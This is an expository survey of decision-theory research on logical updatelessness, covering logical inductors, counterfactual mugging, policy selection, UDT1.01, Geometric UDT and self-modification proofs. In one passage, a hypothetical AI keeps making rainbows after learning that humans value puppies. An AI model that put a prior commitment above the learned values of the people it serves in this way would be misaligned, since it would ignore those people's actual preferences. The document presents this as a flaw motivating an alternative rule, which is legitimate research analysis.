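### An agent that doesn't know the digit yet

One commenter under Diffractor's post objected that an inductor can't predict a digit that is too distant to compute efficiently, and that the game was always about questions the agent can't answer in advance. The objection is fair for an inductor at an early stage, but Diffractor's argument concerns one that has had time to learn the answer. It doesn't settle what an agent should do before then.

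Another commenter described a game, based on the parity of the 10^10th digit of π, in which the agent should pay and Omega doesn't have to alter anyone's calculations. By assumption, nobody can learn anything about this digit with 10^5 steps of computation, and everybody can compute it with 10^100. At the start, Omega and the agent each have only 10^5 steps. Omega estimates and records the probability q that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, both have 10^100 steps. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

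An agent that reliably commits to paying makes q equal to 1. At the start it considers odd and even equally likely, so the commitment is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. If the agent instead computes the digit before choosing a policy, it will refuse to pay when the digit is odd. Omega makes its estimate without knowing the digit, but if it understands how the agent works, it can foresee this policy, so it sets q to 0 and the agent earns nothing. Diffractor advises learning as much as possible before choosing a policy, but only where Omega won't penalise the agent for learning it, so this advice also favours committing at the start.

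An agent in this game can have reason to commit without caring about impossible worlds, because committing is a good bet at the start, as it was for the AI that writes its own successor in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. Diffractor's argument shows that an agent that already knows the digit may have nothing to gain by ignoring it. But an agent that doesn't yet know the digit can still expect to lose money if it will use the digit after learning it.

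However, the agent shouldn't commit to paying in every game with a logical coin. The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* considers an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward that depends on one of them being true. The agent might think each statement is as likely to be true as false, but Omega would never have to pay out. Omega can't cheat like this in the game with the 10^10th digit, because it knows no more about the digit than the agent does when the game begins.

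Diffractor concludes that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the computation that the predictor runs than with caring about impossible worlds. This also fits the commenter's game, where the agent needs to control Omega's early estimate. In a comment on Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), the LessWrong user jessicata writes that when a commitment raises expected utility, a logically updateless agent makes it early enough that even predictors with little computing power can know about it.

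## What did later work try instead?

By April 2017 Garrabrant had given up on universal inductors for this purpose. He went back to ordinary logical inductors and described two obstacles to building a decision theory on them. The first is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. If it has to choose between 5 and 10, a single rich trader can bet that taking 10 would earn nothing. The market cancels a conditional bet when its condition is false, so the agent can keep taking 5 forever and the trader never loses money. The second obstacle, which the 2016 agent also ran into, is that nobody knew how to make an agent updateless about computations.

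### A bit the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant illustrated the lack of updatelessness with a hidden bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b and the predictor doesn't. The agent takes either 5 or 10, and A stands for the amount it takes. Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 when b = 0. The agent's utility is

(A + 100 × b × Q) ÷ 1,000.

The agent therefore always gets something for the amount it takes. If b = 1, it also gets a much larger bonus, provided the predictor expects it to take 5 when b = 0. The predictor has far more computing power than the agent, and can work out correctly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of b. There are four possible policies:

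| Takes when b = 0 | Takes when b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that relies on a logical inductor takes 10 almost every time. When b = 0 there is no bonus, so the prediction doesn't affect its payoff. When b = 1 a high Q would benefit it, but Q depends on what it does when b = 0, which it no longer controls. It averages 0.010 when it could have averaged 0.0575.

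Diffractor's doubt about whether counterlogicals exist doesn't affect this game, because b isn't the result of a calculation. Garrabrant uses sentences that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove and sets their truth values at random, so the predictor can imagine a different bit without changing any mathematics. A Bayesian agent could return to its prior of even odds on b and choose the best policy in the table. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, because its beliefs change with further computation as well as with new facts.

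People face similar problems when they keep secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, even though this does them some social harm, so that their refusals reveal nothing when they do have a secret. Garrabrant also mentions poker, where players try not to let their behaviour reveal their cards.

Garrabrant's 2017 discussion and Diffractor's 2018 defence of the agent that refuses both refer explicitly to the failure of universal inductors. The other proposals below address the same problem as *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* but don't build on its construction.

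### Averages and early stages

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Abram Demski, also at MIRI, responded to the two obstacles. He assumed that the problem of untaken actions was solved and asked whether updatelessness would then be achievable. His agent scores a strategy by its average result over a whole sequence of problems, instead of its result in the current problem. Suppose the nth problem is a counterfactual mugging on the nth digit of π. If half the digits are odd, always paying earns far more on average than refusing, so the agent pays even when it knows that the current digit is even.

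The agent changes strategy only when another strategy's average is ahead by more than a fixed margin, which stops it from switching back and forth forever. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average is then at most this margin below the best available strategy's. The proof assumes that there are finitely many strategies, that their averages converge, and that the effects of early mistakes fade over time.

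However, the answer depends on the sequence. If the sequence contained only the muggings on even digits, paying would lose $100 every time and the agent would refuse, even though it would be facing the same game. Demski compared choosing a sequence to choosing a prior. His rule of thumb was to prefer the broader sequence, but he didn't expect to find a universal one. In a comment, he described the agent as pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it is facing.

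Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) instead uses the ignorance of early stages, which Garrabrant's agent loses as it computes for longer. The agent first runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) < n, and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, here a program that takes the beliefs of stage n and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and applies the policy. If the digit is too hard to work out by stage f(n), the policy of paying looks best, and the agent still pays after computing the digit at stage n.

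Policy selection also works in a game where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller prize beside it. An agent that can simulate the predictor learns whether the box is full, and then has no reason to leave the smaller prize. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty. But with policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), where the best policy is to take only the closed box. If the predictor can simulate that stage, it sees this choice and fills the box.

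The method does not determine f, however. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays on easier digits too, but it also chooses its policy using less sensible beliefs. Demski considered this a real trade-off and called policy selection "just a dirty trick". One commenter suggested using stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use stage f(n). Another replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but base the first decision on even sillier beliefs.

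Policy selection also appears to fail the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent explores at random. According to Demski's proof sketch, the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing is bad and stops crossing except to explore, however slowly f grows.

### A weak agent in charge of a strong one

Also in 2017, Garrabrant gave a reason why updatelessness is much harder for mathematics than for coins. An agent that is uncertain only about coins reasons as well at the start as it ever will, so it can write out a complete policy for its later selves to follow. If the agent is uncertain about computations, its later selves will reason better than it does. It can't list everything they might work out and choose a response to each, so it has to choose a program for them to run and hand control to a reasoner it doesn't understand. Garrabrant called this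 a problem of robust delegation, like that of a person trying to direct a more capable AI.

Policy selection delegates in this way, since the agent chooses the program at stage f(n) and does most of its thinking at stage n, but the choice is final. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to want a different decision rule, and he doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

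Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a planned sequence of ten posts, tries to make updateless decisions practical for an agent with limited computing power. It distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can prepare a response in a lookup table, from unplanned ones, to which it just reacts. A coin landing tails is plannable. The expected utility of a policy is usually unplanned, because the agent has to calculate it before it can fill in the table. The agent could add the possible results of such calculations to the table, but filling in the larger table would require further calculations, whose results would also be unplanned.

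Even a table with no mathematics in it quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions, with one binary observation between consecutive choices. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories, so it has 2^1023 (about 10^308) policies to compare.

UDT1.01 therefore makes decisions as it goes along, and must choose which of the agent's past or present beliefs to use. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor has the agent use its current beliefs to evaluate ordinary effects on the future. To evaluate effects on possibilities it has since ruled out, such as the other side of Omega's coin, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know the result. A later self would see no point in caring about the other side, and an earlier one would rather have waited for more information. Policy selection offers no comparable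 reason to prefer one stage over another. The agent can still break a past self's commitment if much more turns out to be at stake than that self expected.

For this to work, the past self needs sensible beliefs about questions it never considered. An ordinary logical inductor doesn't have them, because its traders bet on only a limited list of sentences each day. It also can't easily work out one extra price later, since each sentence's price may depend on all the others.

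In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor proposes an inductor whose early stages can answer new questions on request. Each answer gets time proportional to the length of the question. An early stage asked about the trillionth digit of π gets about a dozen units of time, because one trillion takes about a dozen digits to write. It can't compute the digit that quickly, so it stays uncertain and the agent pays. If Omega's coin is whether 206,892,346 is even, the early stage can compute the answer immediately and the agent refuses to pay.

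The rule makes the agent's choice depend on how the question is written. Omega could refer to the billionth digit of π as digit number 1 + 1 + 1 + … and take months to finish the question. The early stage would then have time to compute the digit, and the agent would keep its money. Diffractor accepts this, arguing that an agent should have as much time to answer a question as it needs to understand it.

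To build such an inductor, Diffractor pictures a hotel with infinitely many floors, where floor n holds all the sentences of length n. Traders betting on floor n can look only at prices on that floor and the floors below, from the same day or earlier, so the market can compute any single price in a finite number of steps. Traders carry their money up from floor to floor, which keeps them within their budgets even if they bet on infinitely many sentences.

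However, the hotel also blocks some useful trades. Suppose the agent's estimate of its utility is lower than the estimate it expects to have tomorrow. Traders would normally correct this by buying today at the low price. But a sentence about tomorrow's estimate is longer than one about the utility itself, so traders in the hotel can't use the longer sentence's price to decide what to buy. Diffractor had relied on a trade like this to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow a particular algorithm, and hasn't found a replacement.

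Prices on very high floors also stay unreliable, because traders who bet there wait an extremely long time to get their money back. Diffractor concludes that an agent has to expect its early beliefs about very distant questions to be garbage. The hotel wasn't quite enough to make a logical inductor work in UDT1.01. On the sequence's page, an algorithm is promised for the eighth post, but only the first five posts are listed.

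### Learning or committing

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a version of UDT for logical inductors, argued in 2024 that updatelessness inevitably trades off against learning. Knowing a digit of π may help an agent elsewhere, but if the agent lets the digit affect its choice in counterfactual mugging, it loses the benefit of committing to pay. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already updated on them. Otherwise, it has to decide without using what it learned.

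Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self must still decide in advance which facts should influence which actions, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's point doesn't help an agent whose past self had bad beliefs.

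Some researchers have looked for a compromise in which an agent changes some of the probabilities it uses without fully updating on the evidence. LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes such proposals, the earliest from 2023. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) gives a specific rule for this. His example is an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will soon find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under either set of values, what the AI would have made if humans had valued the other thing matters just as much as what it actually makes.

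Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. Demski's alternative treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, in which each gets at least the expected value it would get from an agent that updates. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that minimum. This keeps the AI from completely ignoring one hypothesis in its prior, but it doesn't address Garrabrant's problem of how to stay uncertain about a computation.

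### Proving that an agent won't rewrite itself

People wanted updateless agents largely because such agents should have no wish to change their own decision rule. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) knew of no published proof that UDT has this property. In *Understanding Trust*, they sketched proofs for Dai's original theory, UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, and for his later version, UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once.

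The proof for UDT 1.1 assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Suppose that under one policy, a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will later turn down an offer. Under another, it only pretends to use the soldering iron and later turns down the offer anyway. By assumption, the two policies have the same expected utility. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart like this, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

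Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent must decide what to do as new situations arise. They wanted a proof that still applies when the agent can't predict what its later self will choose, the situation Garrabrant had described as delegation.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but its own beliefs can make it coordinate its separate choices badly. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability r, it expects $5 × r from pressing red and $10 × (1 − r) from pressing green. Red therefore looks better whenever r is above two thirds, and the agent can end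 up pressing red twice.

To exclude such traps, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent judges it separately. Given both assumptions, they show that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They were still dissatisfied, because the agent trusts its later choices only because of an assumption that those choices are good.

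In another theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but doesn't know what they will be. This comes closer to the goal, although each self-modification can change only one response. The theorem also requires the agent to expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it can evaluate now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

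These theorems don't cover uncertainty about computations, for which the paper offers only conjectures. Since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging for $10 and $100 that uses a biased coin. The agent starts out considering every possible bias equally likely, and Omega lets it watch some practice flips before the real one.

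If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same practice flips, the agent should learn from them and refuse to pay once the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. Ten losing practice flips in a row would raise that probability to 11/12. But if Omega bases the reward on how often the agent would pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay. As with Diffractor's auxiliary bit, the agent should update on exactly the information that Omega holds fixed.

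To treat calculations the same way, the agent needs something to count as an observation. Demski and colleagues suggest the inductor's entire list of prices on a given day. But a sentence that records the whole list is far longer than any sentence the market has priced. In unpublished work they describe, Sam Eisenstat adds prices for these long sentences, set so that today's price for any sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is. The move from today's prices to tomorrow's then counts as a Bayesian update on tomorrow's list.

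Like Garrabrant's universal inductors, Eisenstat's method tries to give a logical inductor a prior that an updateless agent can use. But its observations are the inductor's own later beliefs instead of theorems, and *Understanding Trust* cites the original logical induction paper, not the 2016 note. The method is incomplete. An inductor can satisfy Eisenstat's conditions by being certain that its prices will never change, in which case it gave probability zero to every change that occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would exclude such cases and make UDT 1.0 usable with an inductor of this kind.

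In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski is still planning his next theorem of this type. He defends UDT but considers its need for a prior a drawback, and he asks which mathematical truths that prior should contain.
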